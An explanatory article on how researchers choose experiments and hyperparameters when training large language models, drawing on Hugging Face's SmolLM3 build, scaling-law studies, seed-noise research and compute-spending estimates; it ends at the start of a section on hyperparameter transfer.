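# Human research judgement in choosing experiments and hyperparameters for AI development

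## How large models are built and where judgement enters

In AI development, research judgement (often called "research taste") is the ability to decide which experiments to run, with what settings, and what to conclude from them. It matters a great deal to developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They build these models through a long series of experiments, and the last and largest run usually costs too much to repeat.

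A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives out a probability for every token that might come next. At the start of a training run the parameters are random. A program feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that really followed, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the real text more probable. Then it does the same with the next batch, over and over. The measure of error is the loss:

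L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Laboratories rarely publish how they get from first idea to finished model. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually full account from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and releases open AI models. It describes how the company built SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 11 trillion tokens. The main run, the large one that produces the model to be released, used 384 Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 30 days. That is 276,480 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. GPU-hours are a common measure of compute, the amount of calculation a run needs. The other common measure is FLOP, a count of single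 arithmetic operations.

SmolLM3's main run would cost about $550,000 at $2 per H100-hour, the general price given by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a frontier model, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of both ranges give 86 million GPU-hours, about three hundred times the SmolLM3 run.

Training sets a model's parameters, but people choose the hyperparameters, before or during the run. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. The batch size is the number of tokens the program processes before each update. SmolLM3's main run had a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 2.3 million tokens. In Hugging Face's comparison of eight published models, peak learning rates differ by only about a factor of two, but batch sizes range from 2.3 million to 128 million tokens,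 so a team can only partly rely on copying others' choices.

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator used to set the model's initial parameters, produce slightly different models. This seed noise can hide a small real effect. The SmolLM3 team decided against using one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for long documents because its scores varied when the same training was repeated with different seeds. Teams need benchmarks because a lower loss does not always mean a more capable model. For example, training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to predict.

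Researchers run an ablation to find out whether a component helps. They change or remove that component, hold everything else fixed, and compare the results. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3.

### One idea, from paper to main run

The team wanted SmolLM3 to run on phones, work in several languages, and handle long documents. They had struggled to extend the context length (how much text a model can take in at once) of their previous model, SmolLM2, at the end of training, so this time they looked for changes they could build in from the start.

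One candidate concerned word order. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, process the tokens of a text in parallel and have no built-in way to represent their order, so most models add an explicit encoding of each token's position. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues proposed leaving the encoding out, an approach called NoPE, and reported that their models then coped better with texts longer than those in training. In practice, such models tended to do worse on short texts. Yang and colleagues (2025) suggested a compromise that mixes layers with and without the encoding, which the SmolLM3 team took up.

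The team had to decide whether to test it at all, and it skipped other candidates without an experiment. It rejected QK-norm, a technique for keeping training stable, because Yang and colleagues had found that it hurt performance on long texts. It did not try the memory-saving attention design of the Chinese company DeepSeek, because the team's software did not support it yet. Hugging Face advises teams to skip a change unless it will clearly help their particular use or improve their training. This advice is sensible, but following it still requires good guesses, because teams have to predict what the experiment would measure.

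Hugging Face then had to choose the scale and settings for its proxy runs, which are smaller training runs that stand in for a larger one. For most architecture questions, it trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. This takes about a day and a half on eight H100s, or roughly 290 GPU-hours, a thousandth of the main run. The standard settings included a peak learning rate of 0.0005, two and a half times what the main run would use.

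The team trained three versions of the model. The first encoded position in every layer, and the second dropped the encoding from every fourth layer. The third also dropped it from every fourth layer and added document masking, which stops the model from relating tokens in one document to those in an unrelated document in the same stretch of training data. All three had similar losses and benchmark scores.

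The proxy model trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, so these runs could not show the benefit the team wanted on much longer texts. They could only show that the change did no harm on short ones. Hugging Face adopted NoPE with document masking on that evidence and on published claims about long texts. It calls a change "derisked" when tests show either a gain on a target capability or some other real benefit with an acceptable loss of performance. How much loss is acceptable depends on what the team wants from the model, which no run can determine.

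The team then trained the full 3-billion-parameter model in runs of 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the final amount. These were partly de-risking runs, which test whether a planned main run would fail or give disappointing results. The results looked promising.

People disagree about how well results from small models predict results in larger ones. In Hugging Face's experience, a team can confidently rule out a change that hurts a small model, while a change that helps one needs a longer test. But *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) quotes a researcher who described training methods that had never worked on small models and now work. If such cases are common, a team that discards everything that fails in a proxy run will lose some good ideas. Hugging Face makes an exception for training data. It ran its main data ablations at the full 3 billion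 parameters because a very small model may struggle with many languages that a larger one learns easily.

Those data ablations also show that a published recommendation can fail to transfer. Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) recommended that code make up a quarter of the training data, partly because it seemed to improve reasoning in ordinary language. When the SmolLM3 team tried 25%, scores on its English benchmarks dropped significantly. At 10%, they were no better than with no code. The team still used 10% because it wanted a model that could write code.

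Within hours of the team launching the run, training slowed sharply. This was partly because the storage system kept evicting data mid-run, and partly because the data loader built an index that grew with the planned number of training steps, a problem that short test runs had barely exposed. The team repaired both, fixed how the data was shuffled, and relaunched. The run then went smoothly for two days, and the loss was falling. But at around 1 trillion tokens, the model scored lower on benchmarks than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters.

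The team had already tested its changes to the architecture and the data, so to explain the gap it suspected the things it had not tested, above all the method for splitting the model across processors, which the smaller SmolLM2 had not needed. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the splitting, and the split version did worse. The processors that shared a model had all started from the same random seed, which left different pieces of the model with correlated initial parameters. The earlier 3-billion-parameter ablations had used the same splitting, but the problem presumably affected every version equally, so comparing them did not reveal it.

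The team could have continued the run, but it judged that this would produce a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost, so it restarted from scratch.

The finished model handled texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and Hugging Face thinks that NoPE helped. To be certain, it would have had to do a second main run without NoPE, which would have taken another 276,480 GPU-hours. In main runs generally, researchers may notice a bug because it makes the model worse than its predecessor, but they may never find out that an idea was mediocre, because they have no otherwise identical model without it to compare.

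### Engineering, research and taste

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. The researchers Owen interviewed described planning as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as slow, so the time a task takes is a poor guide to how much it matters.

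Replacing SmolLM3's data loader was engineering, and choosing to test NoPE was research. The seed fault is harder to classify. Correcting it took only a few lines of code, but to find it, the team had to question a falling loss curve and then run a controlled experiment.

Research judgement has two parts, problem selection and experimental taste. Problem selection means deciding which questions are worth working on, such as how to make a small model handle long documents. Once the problem is chosen, researchers use experimental taste to design experiments and interpret the results. Choosing hyperparameters is part of experimental taste, at least where no formula can set them.

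Some researchers make nearly the same distinction, using "strategic taste" for picking the goal and "tactical taste" for choosing how to reach it. Others use "research taste" more broadly, for good judgement at any open-ended point in a project where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. This includes sensing whether an odd result deserves another week of work, weighing rival explanations of the same data, and even deciding which of a messy set of findings to share, which has little to do with how a laboratory uses its compute. Anthropic's definition is somewhere in between, covering choosing problems, deciding whether to believe a result, and recognising when an approach is not working.

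The choice of definition matters when someone tries to assess research judgement. A test in which people or AI systems pick the better of two project proposals mostly measures strategic taste. It would show little about whether they would have noticed that SmolLM3 was underperforming.

### How the compute divides

Judgement matters largely because teams lack the compute to try every combination of changes. Ten yes-or-no changes to a model allow 1,024 combinations. Running each once at the scale of the 1-billion-parameter ablations would take about 295,000 GPU-hours, more than SmolLM3's entire main run. At the scale of the 3-billion-parameter ablations, it would take about nine times the GPU-hours of the main run. Hugging Face recommends testing promising changes one at a time and adding each success to the baseline before the next test, which leaves some interactions between changes unexplored.

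Even with those savings, SmolLM3's ablations, debugging and restart took 161,280 GPU-hours, or 58% as much as the main run.

Final training runs seem to account for a much smaller share of compute at a frontier laboratory. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, roughly a tenth, went to the final training runs of models it released. The total derives from investor documents that journalists had seen, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. This assumption has little effect on the result, since the final runs' share would be about 12% with one year and about 8% with three. The figure for the final runs is also rough, because it depends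 on outside estimates of GPT-4.5's cluster and training time and on wide ranges for the other models.

It would be a mistake to read the other nine-tenths as experiments alone. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that it also includes synthetic data generation and basic research. They warn, too, that the shares measure money and not calculation. They convert one to the other like this:

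cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation, the fraction of a processor's peak speed that a run achieves in practice, tends to be lower for experiments because jobs fail and processors sit idle between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run, so the final runs probably accounted for more than a tenth of the computation actually performed.

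Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, and found 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's figure is consistent with this but Z.ai's is not, and with only three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion. SmolLM3's main run took 63% of the compute in Hugging Face's accounts, far more than for any of the three companies, but those accounts cover only the pretraining of a single model and leave out the earlier models from which the team had learned much of its recipe.

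Spending on compute has grown quickly since 2024. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. It also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. For 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes. Newer figures for the split between training and research are harder to find. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides that amount between training and research, so outsiders cannot check whether the one-tenth share estimated for OpenAI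 in 2024 also applies to Anthropic.

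## Choosing which ideas get large amounts of compute

AI laboratories have more ideas for improving their models than compute to test them with, so researchers first predict which ideas will help, then test some of those at a scale their compute allows. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face rejected QK-norm without testing it and tested NoPE in a proxy run. Such a test gives only partial evidence, because an idea may affect a large model differently from a small one.

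### What a good prediction is worth

A short calculation shows roughly how much the first step matters. Suppose a team has n ideas, each of which would change the finished model's benchmark score by an unknown amount. These true gains follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the gains vary. A researcher rates every idea, and the ratings have a correlation of ρ with the true gains. A correlation of 0 means the researcher is guessing, and 1 means the ranking is perfect.

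Put the scores on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If scores and gains are jointly normal, an idea with score s has an expected gain of μ + ρσs. The team picks the idea with the highest score. The highest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution has a known average, mₙ, so:

expected gain of the top-ranked idea = μ + ρ · σ · mₙ

For ten ideas, mₙ is about 1.54. If σ is 1 point and μ is 0, a random pick gains nothing on average, a researcher with ρ = 0.3 gains about 0.46 points, and one with ρ = 0.7 gains about 1.08. Under the same assumptions, the chance of picking the better of two ideas is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is about 60% for the first researcher and 75% for the second.

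Having more ideas to choose from helps only modestly because mₙ grows slowly, from about 2.51 for a hundred ideas to 3.24 for a thousand. The weaker researcher would gain only 0.97 points from a thousand ideas, less than the stronger one gains from ten. If the average idea made the model 1 point worse, the weaker researcher's top pick from ten ideas would do harm on average (−0.54), and the stronger one's would roughly break even (+0.08).

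The team could also test all ten ideas, using proxy runs that measure each gain with a random error of 1 point. Combining predictions and measurements optimally would raise the correlation from 0.3 to 0.72 for the weaker researcher and from 0.7 to 0.81 for the stronger one. Their expected gains would become 1.11 and 1.25 points, shrinking the gap between them from 0.62 to 0.14. Good prediction helps most when tests take a lot of compute or are unreliable, and adds little when a team can test every idea accurately.

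The calculation doesn't account for the fact that ideas take different amounts of compute to test, that some only work together, and that teams usually adopt several. It also treats an idea's gain as a single number, although the gain may depend on the size of the model. Real gains also may not follow a bell curve. If a few ideas are worth far more than all the others, overlooking one of them loses much more than the formula predicts.

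### Compute as a bottleneck

In March 2024, the research organisation Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). It asked each researcher to imagine that every employee at their company had been replaced by 30 digital copies, all as able as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. The company could then put 900 times as much thinking into research, but its compute for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

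The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, far short of 900 times. Most thought the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queued for compute, so more thinking would not speed up progress enormously.

They disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same compute by designing its experiments better. Two thought better design would speed up the experimental part of a project by only 10% to 15%. Two others estimated gains of 2 to 4 times and 2 to 5 times. The fifth gave no figure but expected a smaller gain than from removing every bug, which they estimated at 1.5 to 2 times.

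The sceptics argued, among other things, that competent researchers already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another researcher thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few experiments producing most of the progress, and that the imagined company could run more of those. In terms of the formula, the first argument is that ρ is already close to its ceiling, and the second is that the best ideas are much further above average than they would be under a bell curve. Both could be true, in which case the size of the gain would depend on how often today's researchers miss one of the rare valuable experiments. The interviews give no evidence on that.

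These estimates are of time saved, not of a compute multiplier (how many times less experimental compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same result). The imagined copies were no better at research than the people they replaced, so the respondents were estimating how much further the same judgement would go with more time to think. A company whose researchers had better judgement might gain more. Forethought found the five respondents through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

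At least three of the five expected more from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible than from designing them better. One estimated a tenfold speed-up. But another pointed out that running many small experiments is of limited use if their results do not carry over to large models.

### Forecasting a large run from small ones

A single proxy run per idea shows which idea is ahead at one size. Runs at several sizes show a trend. The loss of a language model usually falls smoothly as training compute grows, and researchers describe the fall with a scaling law, a fitted formula such as:

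L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here C is the training compute and E is the loss that would remain however much compute the team used. A sets the height of the curve and α sets how quickly it falls. To compare two ideas, a team trains several small models with each, finds the values of E, A and α that best fit each set of results, and uses the two fitted formulas to predict the loss at the compute of the main run.

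Suppose the smallest proxy run uses 1 unit of compute and the main run will use 10,000 units. The existing recipe follows L = 2 + 1/C^0.10, and a new idea follows L = 2 + 1.1/C^0.12.

| Compute | Loss with existing recipe | Loss with new idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.100 |
| 10 | 2.794 | 2.834 |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.633 |
| 10,000 (main run) | 2.398 | 2.364 |

The new idea does worse than the existing recipe in all three proxy runs, but the gap keeps shrinking. The curves cross at about 117 units, and in the main run the existing recipe would need 2.4 times as much compute to match the new idea. A team could predict this by fitting both curves to the proxy runs, but would drop the new idea if it looked only at which one did better in them.

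The team could also be misled. If the new idea's true exponent were 0.11 instead of 0.12, the curves would cross at about 13,800 units, beyond the main run, and the idea would narrowly lose. The decision depends on a difference of 0.01 in an exponent that the team has to estimate from small models.

Extrapolating from small runs to much larger ones sometimes works very well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxy runs that used a thousandth of the compute.

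The best-known failure began in 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their scaling laws that, as compute grows, developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of training data. This misled developers for about two years, until Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the first result led developers to train early large language models on too little data. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as which parameters to count and whether to tune the hyperparameters separately at each model size. These choices distort the results of small models most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, at the scale of 2023's models, correcting the mistake was equivalent to having 3.7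 times as much compute, assuming developers had been following the earlier advice.

Many teams also forecast benchmark scores by adding a second formula, an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy. Any error in the first formula carries over into the second. Lourie and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improved predictably with scale.

### How often small-scale rankings hold

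A team choosing between ideas needs to rank them correctly more than it needs to predict their scores accurately. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models give the correct ranking for one kind of decision, the choice of training data. They trained models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. This took about 820,000 H100-hours, three times as much as SmolLM3's main run. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better benchmark scores at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters.

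In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the calculation above, 80% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.81, so picking the best of ten datasets this way would gain about 1.24 times σ. That is a good result, but the jump in scale was modest. The 1-billion-parameter models used only about forty times the compute of the 150-million-parameter ones, while Hugging Face's ablations were used to predict a run a thousand times larger.

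Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes. None gave more accurate decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. Scaling laws can predict when two datasets' trends will cross, which ranking at one size cannot. The trends did cross often, but the researchers found it hard to tell true crossings from noise. Errors in fitting the curves seem to have cancelled out the benefit of predicting crossings.

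However, DataDecide used the same hyperparameters for every dataset at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that companies tune the hyperparameters to suit the data they have chosen. In one experiment, they trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The original version gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

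They explain this with an approximation. After one update on a dataset, the model's loss on separate validation text changes by roughly:

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) · gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, and g and g_val are the gradients of the loss on the dataset and on the validation text. The first term measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. The second depends on H, the curvature of the loss, and at ordinary learning rates it can be large enough to reverse the order of two datasets. As η shrinks, η² shrinks much faster, so only the first term matters.

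Wang and colleagues therefore trained their proxy models with learning rates ten to a hundred times lower than usual. A model trained like this learns very little, but it only has to rank the datasets. They compared the proxies' rankings of 23 datasets with those from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at the low ones. If the results are roughly normal, the proxies ordered at most 78% of dataset pairs correctly at standard rates and about 88% at the low ones. I would not assume that the method works at the frontier, because the largest model had 1 billion parameters and no model saw the same text twice.

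Repeating training text can also reverse a ranking, over a much smaller increase in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares different numbers of passes over a limited amount of Wikipedia-derived text. A model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 repetitions than after 24, but for a model with 80 million, the loss was lower with 24 repetitions by 0.139, which is a large difference. Larger models presumably memorise repeated text sooner, so they benefit less from further repetitions.

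Some reported reversals are less convincing. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares methods of post-training, the further training that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions. Li calls the change in rankings between models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters a complete reversal. On a test of school mathematics, SimPO rose from last of five methods to first, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy good answers, fell from first to last.

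However, the test marked correct answers as wrong if they were in the wrong format. Under more lenient marking, Li reports scores of about 81% and 80% for the two methods at 7 billion parameters, so SimPO's lead almost disappears. Li also never tested the best overall method at 1.5 billion parameters, a form of reinforcement learning, at the larger size. The results still show that a 16-point gap can vanish with scale, but not that the worst method became clearly the best.

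### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues asked whether the benefits of some kinds of ideas depend more on scale than others. They measured each idea by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute a model needs to reach a given loss without the idea, divided by the compute it needs with the idea. A small test accurately estimates an idea's gain at large scale if the gain is constant, but underestimates it if the gain grows with scale.

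One study compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, which takes little compute, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss. Extending the two designs' curves of loss against compute to the compute of 2023's models gives a factor of 352 for an early transformer. In contrast, a transformer with the main design changes made since 2017 had almost the same scaling exponent as one without them, so those changes reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

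This suggests that small tests are reliable for ordinary refinements but underestimate a few ideas that matter enormously. In the paper's reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023, the move to transformers and the corrected balance between model size and data account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. A laboratory could pass over such an idea because its first results would look like those of a modest improvement. An idea could even make small models worse and large ones better. Methods with this history come up in Owen's interviews, and one of Forethought's researchers suggested that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

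Gundlach and colleagues never trained a model with more than 30 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a very long extrapolation. They acknowledge that better hyperparameters might have closed part of the gap for the LSTM, which few people have tried to scale. An earlier analysis of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that changes in scaling exponents had contributed very little. The direct experiment by Gundlach and colleagues seems to me better evidence than a curve fitted to models that differ in many ways at once, but the exact size of the effect is very uncertain.

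*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model of the extreme case, in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute. But the historical pattern may also have arisen because researchers expected their compute to keep growing and so developed methods that suit large scales. In that case, there may be good ideas for small models that few people have looked for.

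Gundlach and colleagues also found that the changes produced a smaller gain together than their individual gains implied. Multiplying the gains measured separately gives a combined gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. A laboratory that funds the five ideas with the best individual results should therefore expect a combined gain smaller than the product of those results.

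### When noise passes for an improvement

Small-scale results are often false even at the scale where they were measured. Someone who runs recipes A and B once each and concludes that the winner is better is assuming that a second run of A would give the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that made this assumption for some time before checking it. The project was fine-tuning an existing model, and the variation between training runs turned out to be about twice as large as the usual error bars, which reflect the limited number of test questions.

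*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model when only the random seeds change. Suppose a team tries ten ideas once each on such a model, and none has any effect. The best-of-ten rule applies to this noise too, so the luckiest idea's loss will on average be 1.54 × 0.0082 ≈ 0.013 below the true loss of the existing recipe. Benchmark scores can be much noisier. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations as high as 2 points of accuracy between seeds at 1 billion parameters, and with that much noise the best of ten useless ideas would look about 3 points better than the existing recipe.

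Even when some ideas do work, the idea that tests best tends to look better than it is. If true gains have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test has an error of the same size, an idea that appears to gain 2 points has an expected true gain of only 1. The right correction depends on how good the researcher expected such ideas to be before the test, so two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same result.

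Li trained 20 versions of DPO, a popular method for training a model on human preferences, with five seeds each. The best variant scored 4.1 points above the original. Taken alone, a difference that large would arise by chance 1.3% of the time. But with 19 variants to compare against the original, the chance that at least one would differ this much is roughly one in five. After correcting for this, Li found that no variant was significantly better than the original. Li also found that a software fault had made some repeated runs identical whatever the seed, which could be mistaken for perfect reliability.

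The obvious remedy is to repeat runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages for training, with five seeds each at 400 million parameters. The worst run with one method beat the best run with the other, so noise is very unlikely to explain the difference. Smaller effects need more runs. With the 300-million-parameter model above, a team would need six runs of each version, or twelve in total, before a difference in loss of 0.01 reached twice its standard error. *ReScraper* describes it as common practice to measure seed noise only at the smallest scale, because repeating larger runs costs too much.

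Noise also varies widely between measures. Two papers test whether training a model on an artificial language of nested brackets before real text helps. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results from three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The gain in average benchmark score was stable, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports unexpectedly high variance in how much training data the technique saved across three runs of identical set-ups. A researcher who ran one seed and looked at one measure could have concluded that the technique helped or that it hurt.

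The problem persists at the size of Hugging Face's ablations. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between them, even when the models differed only in their initial parameters.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a way to estimate the noise with less compute. Training programs save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they go. The variation in score across the last few checkpoints of one run closely tracked the variation between seeds, so a team can tell which benchmarks are noisy without repeating the run. The researchers then divided each benchmark's signal, meaning how widely it separates different models, by its noise. This ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how well rankings carried over from small models to large ones,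 while signal and noise each showed little relation on their own.

### Which scale, which metric and when to doubt

Choosing a scale means trading one source of error for another. An ablation of the full 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 took about as many GPU-hours as eight ablations of the 1-billion-parameter version. With the same compute, a team could screen eight ideas on the small model, test one idea there eight times to cut the noise to about a third, or get a single noisy result on the larger model. Screening eight ideas is best if most ideas are poor and their effects are large. Using the larger model makes sense if the idea's effect probably depends on scale. Researchers have to guess which situation they are in before they have any results, and knowing why an idea should work helps them guess.

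The right metric depends on what the team is changing. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. If that holds, a team can compare two architectures by their loss, which is much less noisy than most benchmarks. It can't compare two datasets this way, because one may be easier to predict.

Small models are hard to compare by benchmark accuracy because they fail nearly all the hard questions. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits-per-byte, which measures how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, the rankings of 150-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models agreed in 90% of pairs with bits-per-byte, up from 51% with accuracy.

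But this compares bits-per-byte at two model sizes, while a developer wants the large model to give correct answers. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether the probability of the correct answer in small models could predict the accuracy of large ones. For programming, the share of correct decisions rose from about chance to 80%, but for mathematics it stayed close to chance. A team choosing data for a model that should be good at mathematics can therefore have a very consistent metric and still not know which dataset to use.

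Deciding when to doubt an extrapolation is harder still, since the fit can look excellent until it fails. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* points out that proxy runs alone cannot show whether a prediction holds across scale. Checking requires larger runs, which leave less compute for new ideas. A laboratory has to decide how much compute to use on these checks without knowing whether anything is wrong.

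Lourie and colleagues are more hopeful about small experiments than most. They found usable scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after trying hundreds of hyperparameter settings at each size, which few teams do. They still warn that small errors compound when a team extrapolates the loss, and they recommend using small runs mainly to learn which way a comparison shifts as models grow. They tested this on the old question of whether a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, should go before or after each main block. Researchers took years to settle on placing them before. In their small experiments, placing them before also worked better, and the advantage grew with model size, but they knew the accepted answer when they started.

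## Setting hyperparameters for a run that cannot be repeated

After settling on an architecture and training data, a team must choose the hyperparameters for its main run. Poor choices can waste much of a run that the team cannot afford to repeat. Formulas and search programs now supply many of these numbers, but researchers still decide which formula to use and when to distrust it.

### What the settings do

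After each batch, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. AdamW, long the standard optimiser for language models, changes each parameter w like this:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because AdamW divides m by √v, a parameter whose recent gradients are similar to each other moves by about η per update, however large those gradients are.

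The last term, weight decay with strength λ, shrinks every parameter by a fraction ηλ at each update. The effect of an old update therefore fades, to about 37% after 1/(ηλ) further updates. That is 50,000 updates at SmolLM3's peak learning rate of 0.0002 and a conventional weight decay of 0.1. Doubling the learning rate would cut it to 25,000, so a team that changes one of these settings often has to change the other.

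The program averages the gradient over all the tokens in a batch, and the random error in this average falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. Quadrupling the batch halves the error but leaves a quarter as many updates from the same data. SmolLM3 trained on 11 trillion tokens in batches of 2.3 million, or about 4.8 million updates.

The learning rate usually changes during training. In the warm-up, it rises from near zero to its peak over the first few thousand updates, because large steps can destabilise a model whose parameters are still random. It then falls according to a schedule, often a cosine curve:

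η(t) = η_end + ½ · (η_peak − η_end) · (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t counts the updates since the warm-up, and T is their planned total. A high learning rate early on makes fast progress, and a low one at the end lets the parameters settle. Since T is in the formula, a team has to choose the run's length before it starts. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, compared 4,842 schedules at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one.

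### How a wrong value shows

If the learning rate is far too high, the run diverges. The loss climbs and does not come back down, or the numbers overflow and training stops. A rate near the highest stable value may only cause loss spikes, sudden jumps that the run usually recovers from. Bad data and faulty hardware can also cause spikes, so a team that sees one has to work out whether to lower the learning rate, skip some data or wait.

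A learning rate that is too low is harder to notice than one that is too high. The loss falls smoothly, but more slowly than it could have, and the team has no better run to compare it with. A batch that is too large has a similar effect, because the run makes too few updates. A bad weight decay can even look like a good one for a while. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows a run in which changing the weight decay made the loss fall faster at first and then level off too early.

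The settings do not have to be exact. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) trained 120 one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, varying only the learning rate and batch size. The loss formed a bowl with a fairly flat bottom, so small errors in either setting made little difference.

A developer cannot run a grid like that at full scale. Repeating SmolLM3's main run 120 times would take 33 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $66 million at $2 per hour and take almost ten years on the same cluster. Repeating GPT-4.5's run as many times would take over 10 billion GPU-hours and cost about $20 billion, using the low-end estimate of the model's size. The grid also covers only two settings. Trying every combination of five values each for the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, warm-up and final learning rate would take 3,125 runs.

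### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Developers tune hyperparameters on small models, but the best settings for a small model are often wrong for a large one. Hyperparameter transfer uses rules to adjust the settings for the larger model. The best-known set of rules is μP (maximal update parametrisation). *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used it to carry settings to larger models without tuning them again.

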